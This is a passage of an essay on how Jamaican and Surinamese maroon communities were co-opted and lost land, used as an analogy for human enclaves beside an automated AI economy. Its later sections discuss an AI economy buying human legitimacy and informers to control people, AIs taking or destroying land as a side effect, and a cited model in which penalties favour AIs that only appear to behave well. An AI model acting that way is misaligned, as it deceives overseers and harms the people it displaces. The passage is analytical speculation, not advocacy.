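Ordinary paid work can make a community more vulnerable to its employer. In 1759 the colony paid maroons to build a road across eastern Jamaica that passed close to Moore Town. Sivapragasam points out that such roads let maroons come quickly to the militia's aid, but also let the colony's forces reach the maroon towns.

### Soldiers and slave-catchers

The maroons proved their value to the colony in 1760, when more than a thousand slaves joined a revolt led by Tacky. About 60 white people and hundreds of Black people died. Davy, a maroon officer from Scott's Hall, chased Tacky and shot him dead. The colony executed or deported at least 600 rebels. The Assembly had previously used names such as "Crawford-Town negroes" for the people of the treaty towns, but that year it began calling them maroons to distinguish its allies from the slaves in revolt.

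These allies expected payment. The maroons of Scott's Hall refused to march against Tacky until the colony paid what it owed them for catching runaways. The Leeward Maroons also complained about their pay and at times refused to fight. The Assembly took until the 1780s to settle its debts from the revolt.

Maroons earned 40 to 50 shillings for each runaway they returned. They could also claim payment for a dead runaway by handing in a pair of ears, and planters complained that this encouraged maroons to kill people the planters wanted back as workers. The Assembly therefore added a payment for bringing in a living captive, of a shilling a mile for the first five miles and sixpence a mile after that, so a 20-mile journey earned an extra 12 shillings and sixpence. From 1775 the Assembly usually set aside £500 a year for hunting parties, but it often paid late. In 1785 the maroons of Scott's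 Hall again refused to go out until they received cash for their previous expedition.

deGroot and colleagues write simply that the maroons hunted runaways as they had promised. Sivapragasam finds that they did it rather badly. In 1833 the four remaining towns reported 209 captures: 130 by Moore Town, 55 by Scott's Hall, 19 by Charles Town and 5 by Accompong. Planters at the time listed up to 3,000 slaves a year as long-term runaways, so the maroons caught perhaps 7 per cent. The true share was probably higher, because maroons often returned people without telling their superintendent. But in 1832 maroons searching the eastern mountains came across a village of 22 houses, big enough for 500 people, where runaways had been living for years.

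The number of captures also leaves out people who stayed on the plantations because they feared the maroons. Western Jamaica had few runaway communities while Trelawny Town's men patrolled Cockpit Country, and larger ones formed after the colony deported the town's maroons in 1796. But the war before the deportation had also given hundreds of slaves a chance to escape, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the maroons' absence.

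### How maroon officers lost their towns

At first the white men the colony sent to live in the towns had little authority. In 1742 some Leeward Maroons joined a slave revolt, and Cudjoe and his fellow leader Accompong put it down. The colony sent two of the captured maroons home, probably hoping for a reconciliation. Cudjoe hanged them, although his treaty did not allow him to execute anyone.

Few later leaders could have defied the colony like this. After the colony formed military companies in 1744, the superintendents gradually took control of the maroons' pay. They organised the paid expeditions and gave out the market tickets. The captains, who could no longer punish by death, had few rewards or threats of their own.

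The new arrangement split Crawford's Town, where the colony had replaced the Windward leader Quao with Edward Crawford. In 1754 Quao's supporters killed Crawford, burned much of the town and seized the three white men living there. The force that defeated them included 23 maroons from the town and others from neighbouring settlements. The governor pardoned Quao's captured officers, treating them far more leniently than the colony treated rebel slaves. But the Assembly then passed a law that put each town under a single white superintendent.

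Sivapragasam thinks that most people in the town supported the colony, and cites where they went afterwards. Crawford's supporters settled in Charles Town, which had 226 people by 1770, while Quao's supporters joined Scott's Hall, which had only 42. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Charles Town was only three miles from the old site and some families may simply have chosen the shorter move.

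Where maroon leaders were stronger, the colony waited for them to die. Cudjoe was dead by the end of 1764, and Accompong, the successor named in the treaty, took Cudjoe's badge of office. The governor, Roger Hope Elletson, told the superintendent to take the badge from Accompong and give it to a man named Lewis. Superintendents' salaries rose with their power. The superintendent at Crawford's Town received £25 in the early 1750s, and by the 1770s the one at Trelawny Town earned £300 a year. By 1796 Scott's Hall had no maroon officers.

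Individual maroons could still do well under this system. In 1774 a maroon called Sam Grant killed a white ship's captain and fled to Moore Town. The colony sent warships to the nearest port, and the maroons handed him over. A colonial court then acquitted him, which it would hardly have done for a slave, and he later became the leading officer of Charles Town. But the colony had shown that it could try a maroon for his life.

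### The argument over betrayal

Mavis Campbell's 1988 history of the Jamaican Maroons has "Resistance, Collaboration & Betrayal" in its subtitle. According to Sivapragasam, Campbell argues that the maroons lost the slaves' support by hunting runaways and suppressing revolts, and that this led to Trelawny Town's defeat in 1796. The sociologist Orlando Patterson accuses Cudjoe of "a completely unnecessary sellout".

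Sivapragasam considers such judgements more emotional than scholarly. Hundreds of runaways fought for Trelawny Town, and a maroon leader made two of them captains. When the town surrendered, many runaways passed themselves off as maroons. The courts had nearly 150 of the runaways executed or sold abroad. Maroons and slaves also had personal ties. About 20 women on one neighbouring estate reportedly had children by maroon men, and a superintendent later complained that his maroons were "too intimate and friendly" with nearby slaves to want to catch them.

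This is good evidence against Campbell's explanation of the defeat, but much weaker evidence against the charge of betrayal. After decades of sending runaways back, Trelawny Town welcomed them when it needed fighters. In 1776 and again in 1791, slaves planning revolts in western Jamaica hoped the town would join them, and both times it sided with the colony. Inefficiency at hunting runaways is also a weak defence, since the hunters still returned 209 people in a single year.

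A better defence is that the maroons had few alternatives. Cultural Survival's *Maroon Autonomy In Jamaica* notes that slave troops had been the greatest threat to them before 1739, because the colony offered slaves freedom for fighting maroons. Cudjoe's people were starving when he made peace, and no small community could fight indefinitely.

That is a better excuse for the treaty than for what some maroons did once they were safe. Maroons owned about 20 slaves in 1773, 68 in 1807 and 123 in 1829. They had bought many of these people, and when Britain abolished slavery, Moore Town's maroons demanded compensation for 59 of them.

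The maroons secured their own safety in ways that harmed people who were still enslaved. The people a maroon town caught could face flogging, mutilation or death, though the town could reasonably value its own children's freedom above that of strangers. Some Jamaicans have not forgiven this. Cultural Survival quotes a 2001 letter to a Jamaican newspaper whose writer accused the maroons of doing "an excellent job of ensuring that slavery continued".

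### What people could sell to an automated economy

An automated economy would not need anyone to catch runaway workers. It might still benefit from help in dealing with people who could disrupt it, particularly while those people had some influence over armies, courts and elections. Nobody knows which services it would pay for, but the maroons' experience suggests some possibilities.

People could sell legitimacy. If an AI company wanted to buy a valley for its data centres, a respected local council could make the purchase look fair by announcing that everyone had freely agreed to it. Some laws also require a human. Every British company must have at least one human director, so an AI that ran a company could pay somebody to hold the post and sign whatever it produced.

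Co-opted humans could also police other people or persuade them to cooperate. Maroons were useful to the colony because they knew the forest and could fight in it. Human agents might similarly know which of their neighbours were planning a protest or hiding equipment. People might also believe a friend who told them resistance was hopeless, even if they would not believe a machine.

A group that controlled something scarce, such as a mine or a chip factory, would have more bargaining power. Selling copper for hospital equipment would be trade, but selling chips for a system that watched and controlled other communities would be co-optation, even if the sellers never met the people they harmed.

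Someone who took a community's complaints to an AI and came back with better terms would be more like an ambassador than a collaborator. But the stronger side may decide who keeps that job, as Jamaica's Assembly did when it removed Trelawny Town's superintendent, John James.

### Why it works for a few and not for everyone

Suppose an automated economy would pay $10 billion a year for human help in keeping order. That would come to $100,000 each if shared among 100,000 people, but only $1.25 each among 8 billion. Policing also has value only if there are people left to police. Jamaica could give a few small towns their freedom in return for help in controlling the slaves, but it could not have offered all the slaves the same bargain without ending slavery.

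Small groups can also undercut one another. For example, two communities might each be able to help an automated economy control the other. The table gives invented values for what one community gets in each case.

| Its choice | If the other refuses to help | If the other helps |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 6 | 1 |
| Help | 8 | 3 |

Each community gets more by helping, whatever the other does. But if both help, each gets 3, and if both refused, each would get 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Something similar happened in Jamaica, where Accompong fought for the colony against Trelawny Town. The Assembly had often settled land disputes by buying the disputed land for the maroons, but once Trelawny Town was gone, it began to side with the planters.

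Communities might avoid this if they agreed to refuse such work and could punish anyone who broke the agreement. They would have to agree early, because the first to accept the work could help the stronger side detect and break up the others' plans.

The protection would also end when machines could do the job better. Drones and payment-monitoring software could replace most human informers. An AI that spoke every language and could talk to each person for hours might become more persuasive than any neighbour. A group with a scarce input would keep its leverage longer, but Mohseni's model implies that this leverage would end once the AI could do without the input or take it.

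Legitimacy by definition has to come from people, but an AI economy would have a reason to buy it only while human opinion could still cause trouble. Once no voter, judge or soldier could stop it, it would not need anyone's approval. People who sold it their approval, or talked others out of resisting, would help it reach that point sooner.

### Keeping the name and the land

A community can also lose its autonomy without serving against anyone, if its members turn to outside institutions. Cultural Survival describes how this happened in Jamaica's maroon towns in the first half of the twentieth century, when maroons began taking disputes with one another to outside courts. Some magistrates sent them back to the maroon leaders, but others heard the cases, which weakened the leaders and their councils without anyone having to abolish the maroons' own system of justice.

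The state can meanwhile honour a community's autonomy in public. Jamaican prime ministers have received maroon delegations and visited the towns for their celebrations. But when some maroons claimed that their treaties allowed them to grow cannabis, successive governments sent police and soldiers to raid the farms. Cultural Survival judges that the state has mostly tolerated the idea of maroon autonomy as long as it has made little practical difference.

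An enclave beside an automated economy could be co-opted in the same way. It might have its own land, council and flag, while an AI diagnosed its illnesses, guarded its borders and advised its council. A farmer who disliked the council's ruling on a boundary with a neighbour might ask the AI for a second opinion, and the neighbour might agree that the AI's answer was fairer. If enough people did this, the council would have little left to decide, even though each of them could be better off for having asked.

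Using such services does not in itself end autonomy, which depends mainly on whether the community could refuse its provider's demands and live with the consequences. Suppose it would need three months to find another source of insulin. With six months' supply in store it could refuse, but with two weeks' supply it would probably have to give in. If the provider made no demands, the community might never find out how weak its position was.

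Handing over defence is more dangerous, because a force that can protect a village can also occupy it. If outsiders controlled the machines on the border, the enclave would in effect have a foreign garrison. Local control would help only if the villagers understood the machines well enough to know that nobody else could override them.

Dependence on advice is the hardest kind to notice. A council that followed an AI's recommendations 99 times out of 100 could still be in charge if its members understood the reasons for them and could have decided otherwise. But their children might never learn to manage the water supply or settle an inheritance without help. When they joined the council, they could still have the legal right to reject the AI's advice but not know what to do instead.

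### The Amish as a test

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, have kept control of their way of life while relying on outsiders for much of what they need. Most refuse to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, but they hire drivers and go to hospital when seriously ill. Each congregation, usually of 20 to 40 families, sets its own rules on technology, considering how a device would affect family and community life. Many allow a shared telephone in a hut by the road but not one in the house.

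They settle these questions as a group, so no family has to give up a convenience while its neighbours adopt it. The maroons who went to outside courts had no such rule to stop them.

Amish autonomy also depends partly on a government that could override it but usually doesn't. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school beyond the eighth grade. Ten years later it ruled that an Amish employer had to pay social security taxes for his workers despite his religious objections. Congress did not exempt such employers until 1988.

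Advanced AI's influence would be harder to limit than a car's. An Amish family can hire a driver to take them to hospital without involving him in how they run their congregation, but a single AI could treat their children, manage their accounts and advise them on their rules. An enclave could, like the Amish, set limits on a technology before people depend on it. It might require its council to reach its own view before consulting an AI, train nurses to work without one, and switch the system off for a month each year to check that everyone could cope. But if the AI were a much better doctor than the nurses, people could die during that month, and the council would have to justify the shutdown every year to the parents of sick children.

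## When a community is no longer useful and its land is wanted

Jamaica's colonial government no longer needed slave-catchers after slavery ended there in the 1830s, nor did Suriname's after 1863. The maroon communities with treaties still held their land, but the governments now wanted little from them. In the twentieth century, companies began to want some of that land for bauxite, electricity, timber and gold. An enclave beside an automated economy could end up in a similar position, because the economy would have no use for the enclave's people but might have a use for their land.

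### Jamaica's law of 1842

By the time slavery ended, Jamaica's maroons could live without the colony's pay. According to Sivapragasam, the maroons of Charles Town sold £1,800 worth of arrowroot and coffee in local markets in 1818. In the late eighteenth century, the Assembly had usually budgeted only £500 a year for hunting runaways across the whole island. The population of the maroon towns grew from 853 in 1808 to 1,563 in 1841, while the number of slaves in Jamaica fell by about 8 per cent between 1808 and 1834. Sivapragasam attributes the maroons' growth to their varied crops and to mountain villages with few mosquitoes.

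After emancipation, the Assembly tried to merge the maroons into the rest of the Black population. Its Maroon Lands Allotment Act of 1842 was meant to cancel the treaties and divide each town's common land into individually owned plots. The Windward Maroons had at first welcomed talk of reform, because they wanted to travel freely around the island, but they did not want to lose the land. The Charles Town maroons protested that their land contained "the bones of their ancestors".

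Charles Town and Scott's Hall lost some land under the Act. Accompong and Moore Town ignored it, and the government did not force them to comply. They were more remote than the other two towns but also had more people (436 and 665 in 1841, against 357 and 105), so it is hard to tell whether distance or numbers helped them more. The land was also less tempting by then. A sugar boom had made planters eager for Trelawny Town's land in the 1790s, but after emancipation Jamaican sugar went into a long decline and planters abandoned many estates.

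According to Cultural Survival, the government soon found that breaking up the communities did not necessarily serve its interests. In 1865 Moore Town's maroons helped put down the Morant Bay rebellion and captured its leader, Paul Bogle. Critics condemned their cruelty, and the colony never called on them to fight again. Military usefulness therefore cannot explain why they kept their land over the next hundred years.

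### The land tax after independence

Jamaica became independent in 1962 with a constitution that did not mention the maroons' status. Officials seem to have assumed that the treaties had lapsed. The maroons replied that they had made their treaties with the British Crown, not with the ancestors of the new government.

During the 1960s and 1970s, successive governments demanded that people on maroon land pay tax on the plots they occupied. Accompong and Moore Town refused to divide the land or pay the tax, and again no government forced them. About forty years after independence, the two towns still paid no tax on the land.

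Enforcing the tax would have brought in little money, and the government might have had to evict people whom many Jamaicans admired. The state itself had declared the Windward leader Nanny a national hero and put an imaginary portrait of her on the $500 note. Sympathy and organisation worked together here. The maroons made the tax harder to collect by refusing as a group, and their fame made the government less willing to enforce it.

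### Minerals in Cockpit Country

Accompong has 788 people on about 4 square kilometres. According to Our Today's *Jamaican Govt hit with historic lawsuit by Accompong Maroons* (2022), its leaders sued the government in May 2022 for title to land within a Cockpit Country boundary that encloses 116,218 hectares, about 290 times the area of the village. They accused the government of unlawfully letting companies mine the land for bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but did not ask the Jamaican court to rule on their sovereignty. In January 2023 their chief, Richard Currie, told IRIE FM (2023) that the case had already been postponed several times.

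That same month, other opponents of mining had more success. Jamaica Observer's *Court ruling sparks concern in bauxite/alumina sector* (2023) reports that environmentalists and residents won a Supreme Court injunction stopping two companies from mining in the area under one lease. The Supreme Court of Jamaica (2026) later struck down as unconstitutional a minister's approval of mining in the Dry Harbour Mountains, north-east of Cockpit Country, and neither ruling depended on a maroon treaty.

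Maroons have allies in these disputes because many other Jamaicans also want the hills left intact. SAPIENS's *Lessons From Mars—and Jamaica—on Sovereignty* notes that Cockpit Country supplies 40 per cent of western Jamaica's fresh water, although its maroon villages have poor access to water. An enclave could gain similar protection by living on land that powerful neighbours wanted to keep undeveloped. The protection would be weaker if those neighbours were machines that did not need drinking water.

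### How sovereign is Accompong?

Jamaica's government has been much firmer about sovereignty than about tax. In January 2022 Prime Minister Andrew Holness said that "not one inch of Jamaica will come under any other sovereign authority" (The Gleaner, *Currie hits back, touts Maroon sovereignty*, 2022). In July 2024, residents of Quickstep, a village on the edge of Cockpit Country, stopped Forestry Department staff from leaving, which led to a stand-off with the police. Currie accused the government of trying to siphon off the maroons' resources (Frater, *Currie invokes right to defend Maroon territory against state agencies*, 2024).

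Hurricane Melissa then damaged much of Accompong in late 2025. Currie turned down the army's help with rebuilding, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Maroon community rejects gov’t offer for JDF support in rebuilding efforts* (2025), but the village accepted civilian aid. Holness spoke there a month later and promised to finish repairing roofs, restore the water supply and improve the sports field (*Accompong Town Maroon Anniversary Celebration*, 2026). He told the maroons that they were "part of the Jamaican sovereignty" and admitted that governments had underinvested in their communities for decades.

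Currie accepted his offer of talks. In The Gleaner's *From resistance to republic* (2026), Currie agrees that maroons are Jamaicans but calls them "first nation Jamaicans", distinct from the Jamaicans of the state. The two men could share a stage because neither had to settle what this meant for minerals or policing.

A few months later, two former chiefs, Meredith Rowe and Ferron Williams, objected to the timetable for Accompong's election and asked the government to intervene. Accompong's constitution calls for an election every five years on 18 February and allows a delay of no more than three months, according to Radio Jamaica News' *Accompong Chief Currie urges calm amid delayed Maroon elections*. Currie's administration set the 2026 vote for 22 May. In The Gleaner's *Former Maroon chiefs accusing Chief Currie of manipulating upcoming election* (2026), Williams says Currie added 1,401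 names to a list of 1,408 voters within three months. If he is right, the list had more than three times as many people as the village.

Rowe went to the Supreme Court in Kingston, and his lawyers said a judge had suspended the election until a hearing. IRIE FM's *Accompong Electoral Committee says man who sought injunction from court not qualified* (2026) reports that the committee said Rowe could not stand anyway, because candidates must have lived in or near Accompong for three years in a row.

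A small community can badly need an outside court when its own leaders control the voters' list. But each case it brings there gives the state a say in who governs the community. An enclave would be safer with its own trusted way of settling disputed elections, perhaps through judges from other communities.

### The dam at Afobaka

Suriname's maroons held far more land than Jamaica's, and the outside economy took much more of it. In 1958 the Surinamese government agreed with the American aluminium company Alcoa to dam the Suriname River at Afobaka to power a smelter. From 1964 the river rose behind the dam, forming a lake of about 1,500 square kilometres that flooded dozens of villages. About 6,000 people, most of them Saramaka, had to move.

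The Saramaka's treaty of 1762 did not stop the flooding of their villages. Officials treated the forest as state land on which the Saramaka happened to live, and offered very little compensation. The engineers wanted the river's power, and getting it meant flooding the valley where the villages stood. This did not require anyone to hate the Saramaka or want their labour.

Alcoa closed the smelter in 1999, but the lake is still there. A community can lose its land permanently to a use that lasts only a few decades.

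### The Saramaka case

In the 1990s the government began granting logging and mining concessions on much of the remaining territory. The Saramaka learned of some of these concessions only when workers arrived. Village leaders formed an association, mapped their land and in 2000 petitioned the human rights commission of the Organization of American States. The commission referred the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Suriname, and the Saramaka won in *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007).

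The Court ordered Suriname to mark out Saramaka territory and legally recognise the people's collective ownership of it. Until then, the state needed their consent before allowing activities that would affect the territory. Afterwards it could still approve development there, but only if it consulted the Saramaka according to their customs, gave them a reasonable share of the benefits and had independent experts assess the harm beforehand. A large project with a major impact would also need their free, prior and informed consent. Under that standard, the government could not have built the Afobaka dam as it did.

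Suriname largely failed to carry out the orders on land. LSE's *“Development” versus human rights* (2018) reports that the state put off complying by arguing that it could settle the Saramaka's claims only as part of a wider review covering all Indigenous and maroon peoples. In 2015 the Court ruled against Suriname again, this time over the Kaliña and Lokono peoples. Mongabay's *As logging booms in Suriname, forest communities race to win land rights* (2024) reported that Suriname was still the only country in South America that did not formally recognise such territorial rights.

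The International Land Coalition's *Empty promises in Suriname* calculates that since 1993 the government has granted concessions on 447,000 of the Saramaka's roughly 1.5 million hectares, and that the concessions have damaged more than 60,000 hectares of forest. Some of them predate the 2007 judgment, so the total doesn't measure how far the state defied it, but the coalition found that the government kept granting concessions afterwards. Both ENDS's *Illegal logging is devastating Suriname's forest* describes a 42.7-kilometre logging road through Saramaka land, and says the government had still not acted on a map of the territory that the Saramaka presented in 2013.

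Still, the judgment gave the Saramaka a public standard that they could hold the government to. According to the campaign's own account (Saamaka People, 2026), the government approved a gold-mining concession in April 2024, almost half of it on Saramaka territory. In December 2025 more than 125 Saramaka signed or supported a declaration rejecting it, then marched to deliver it to the president and the national assembly. They used the state's own forest-monitoring maps to show the overlap. By February 2026 the project was on hold, though the campaign says that people who spoke out were receiving threats.

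### What protected the communities

Low demand for their land probably protected Accompong and Moore Town more than anything else did. Both towns defied the 1842 law and the land tax, and the government would have gained little by enforcing either. The Saramaka were at least as well organised, had a much larger population and won an international judgment. They still lost far more land, because it contained a river worth damming, valuable timber and gold.

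Organisation mattered most when the government had little to gain. Evicting several hundred people might cost a government more than it could collect from them in tax, but a few hundred people could not make a dam or gold mine unprofitable just by refusing to leave. The Saramaka's march helped delay a mine, but they had to persuade a government that cared about its reputation and about voters, and they had evidence that it could not easily dismiss.

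Courts worked best when a government was willing to obey them. The Inter-American Court has no police force, and Suriname could delay complying for years without losing much. Jamaica's courts could stop a mining company more quickly, but they were part of the state whose authority Accompong disputed. Public sympathy brought the maroons new roofs and visits from prime ministers, but not legal title to the land they claimed.

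An automated economy would weaken several of these protections, because evicting people could be easy and the economy's rulers might not need votes. Courts and sympathy could still matter a great deal if people controlled the economy. Otherwise, an enclave would depend mainly on its land not being worth taking, or on AIs choosing to leave it alone.

### How fast could the land run out?

Land that nobody wants today may be wanted later. An activity that covered 1 per cent of the world's land and doubled every year would cover 64 per cent after six years and all of it after about 6.6. People living on the remaining 36 per cent at the end of the sixth year might not have felt much pressure until a few months before the activity reached them.

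Data centres are nowhere near this point. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and in November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030. Solar farms that averaged 10 watts per square metre over day and night would need about 11,400 square kilometres to supply all of the projected amount. That is less than the territory the Saramaka claim and about 0.008 per cent of the world's land.

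Growth from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours in five years means doubling about every 4.8 years. The table shows how long an activity would take to cover all land if its growth never slowed.

| Share of land at the start | Doubling time | Years to cover all land |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.8 years | 32 |
| 0.008% | 1 year | 14 |
| 0.008% | 4.8 years | 65 |

If the activity doubles every year, starting with 125 times less land delays the end by only about seven years, so the growth rate matters more than the starting area. Growth would slow as good sites and materials ran out, and an AI could also build at sea, in space or around nuclear reactors. But robots that could make more robots might multiply much faster than today's construction industry grows.

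For now, data centre developers mostly compete for sites with good grid connections. The agency reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support. A community in a remote valley is therefore safer than one beside a power line, though it would lose that advantage if developers brought their own power supply.

Even a small enclave could have valuable land. Solar panels over all 4 square kilometres of Accompong would produce about 40 megawatts on the same assumption, or 4 per cent of what a one-gigawatt data centre needs. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would sell for about $18 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for each resident, before the cost of the panels. Accompong's steep hills would make the panels expensive to install, which would help protect the land, much as Cockpit Country's terrain once protected it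 from sugar planting.

### A tax that grows with the price of land

A rising land price can also force people out without anyone seizing their fields. An enclave that owned $10 million of land would owe $100,000 a year under a 1 per cent land tax. If it had as many people as Accompong, that would be about $127 each, which they might earn by selling crafts. If the land price rose a hundredfold, they would owe $10 million a year, or nearly $12,700 each, while earning no more than before.

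The residents' wealth would be in their land, and they could sell some of it to pay the tax. With an annual tax of 1 per cent of the land's value, selling 1 per cent of what remained each year would cover the tax at any price, but they would have lost half their land after 69 years. Leasing would be better if rents were high enough. If a year's rent were 4 per cent of the land's price, leasing out a quarter of the land would pay the tax on all of it. But rents are often low compared with prices when buyers expect prices to keep rising. If rent were only 1 per cent, the enclave would have to lease out all its land.

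Accompong's refusal to pay tax on its common land was therefore worth more than the small sums it saved at the time. An enclave could seek a permanent exemption, or a tax based on what its land earns as farmland. Many American states already tax farms the second way so that rising land prices don't drive farmers out. Both arrangements depend on a government that wants the farmers to stay.

### Would an AI leave people alone?

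Barnett's argument that AIs would have little reason to harm people who controlled very little fits Jamaica after 1865 fairly well. The colony no longer needed the maroons and mostly forgot about them. The dam at Afobaka supports the usual objection, that AIs could harm people without any hostility because they wanted their land. The Saramaka lost their villages to people who had nothing against them but wanted the valley for a reservoir.

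Yudkowsky replies that an AI would not spare resources just because the amount was small, any more than Bernard Arnault gives $77 to everyone who would like it. But Arnault can keep his money by doing nothing, while an AI would have to act to take a village's land. If clearing a few awkward hillsides took more effort than they were worth, even an indifferent AI would leave them alone.

This helps only while taking the land requires a separate effort. At Afobaka, the dam would flood the villages unless the planners chose to spare them, which would have meant a lower dam and less electricity. Likewise, an AI whose factories polluted a whole region or changed its climate would have to make an extra effort to spare a small enclave. Without that effort, the enclave might be destroyed as a side effect, even if the AI never tried to seize it.

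The physicist Max Tegmark describes a more orderly possibility in *Life 3.0* (2017), in which property rights let people live peacefully alongside superintelligent machines. Machines occupy some zones, people and machines share others, and people keep the most advanced machines out of the rest. People in these last zones might be poor compared with the machines, but they could live well by any earlier standard.

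The scenario depends on machines continuing to respect the property rights of people who cannot enforce them. Jamaica's law of 1842 suggests another weakness. The law threatened maroon communities because it would have given maroons individual property rights, allowing them to sell their plots one at a time.

### Setting land aside on purpose

A government or an AI could also preserve land because it wanted to. *AI 2040*, a scenario about how the world might manage the arrival of advanced AI, describes a future called Plan A in which 99 per cent of the world becomes some kind of preserve. Industry grows in special zones, and many people move to arcologies, which are very large, dense, self-contained settlements. Governments today protect only about 18 per cent of the world's land and are struggling to reach 30 per cent by 2030.

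Readers disagree about how plausible this is. One critic asks who would push for so much conservation, what would happen to people who refused to move, and who would pay for the upkeep, since abandoned buildings fall down and many parks need constant work. If the market decided, the richest communities might preserve their own surroundings at everyone else's expense. The critic also doubts that AIs would know enough to manage particular places, because much of that knowledge is held only by local people who may not want to share it.

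Defenders answer that AIs could do the maintenance. They also suggest that many preserves would be today's inhabited places, where planning rules already slow development. One of them expects even an early superintelligence to need no more than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface, and probably 10 to 10,000 times less. Minerals and energy would run short before land did.

These estimates describe how much land an AI would need at first. If its needs doubled every year, starting at a ten-thousandth of 1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would add only about 13 years before the land ran out. The scenario's preserves would last only if somebody could limit that growth. The critic sees a related problem with the special zones, which attract industry partly because they are exempt from ordinary planning law. If strong property rights and planning rules are supposed to protect everyone else, it is risky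 to build the new economy in places designed to avoid them.

Land protected for wildlife is also not always safe for the people who live there. The Inter-American Court found in 2015 that Suriname had failed to ensure the Kaliña and Lokono could use and help manage nature reserves, according to CGLJ's *IACtHR Confirms Indigenous Peoples’ Land and Access to Information Rights*. An enclave in a reserve would need a written right to farm, cut wood and build houses there. Otherwise an AI that cared deeply about forests might decide that the people were damaging them.

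### Would goodwill last?

AIs willing to spare an enclave might lose out to AIs that are not. In Lo and Zhao's November 2026 model, helpful systems spread only if people reward them specifically, because any general benefit also goes to their rivals.

If AIs can keep growing without human help, the rewards people offer them for being helpful can become too weak to matter, even if the AIs get no better at repairing themselves. People have a limited amount of help to divide among a growing number of AIs, so each one gains less from being helpful. People could penalise bad behaviour instead, but if they cannot judge behaviour accurately, very strong penalties may favour systems that only appear to behave well. Once people remove the penalties, the good behaviour gradually disappears unless something else rewards it. Lo and Zhao also find that AIs may keep helping people, but too little for humanity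 to survive.

An enclave that had rejected AI would have no help to offer in return for being left alone. An AI that spared it would therefore lose the use of its land and gain nothing, unless people or other AIs outside the enclave rewarded restraint. But the loss might be tiny. If two lines of AI systems each make up half the AI population, and one grows 1 per cent less in each generation because it leaves land to people, that line's share falls from 50 to about 27 per cent after 100 generations. If it grows only 0.01 per cent less, it still has almost 50 per cent.

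This simple calculation, which is not part of Lo and Zhao's model, suggests that being small could help an enclave more than Yudkowsky's argument implies. Smallness gives an AI no reason to care about people. But if an AI already cares a little, or somebody rewards it a little for restraint, competition would take much longer to remove its willingness to spare 4 square kilometres than its willingness to spare a continent.
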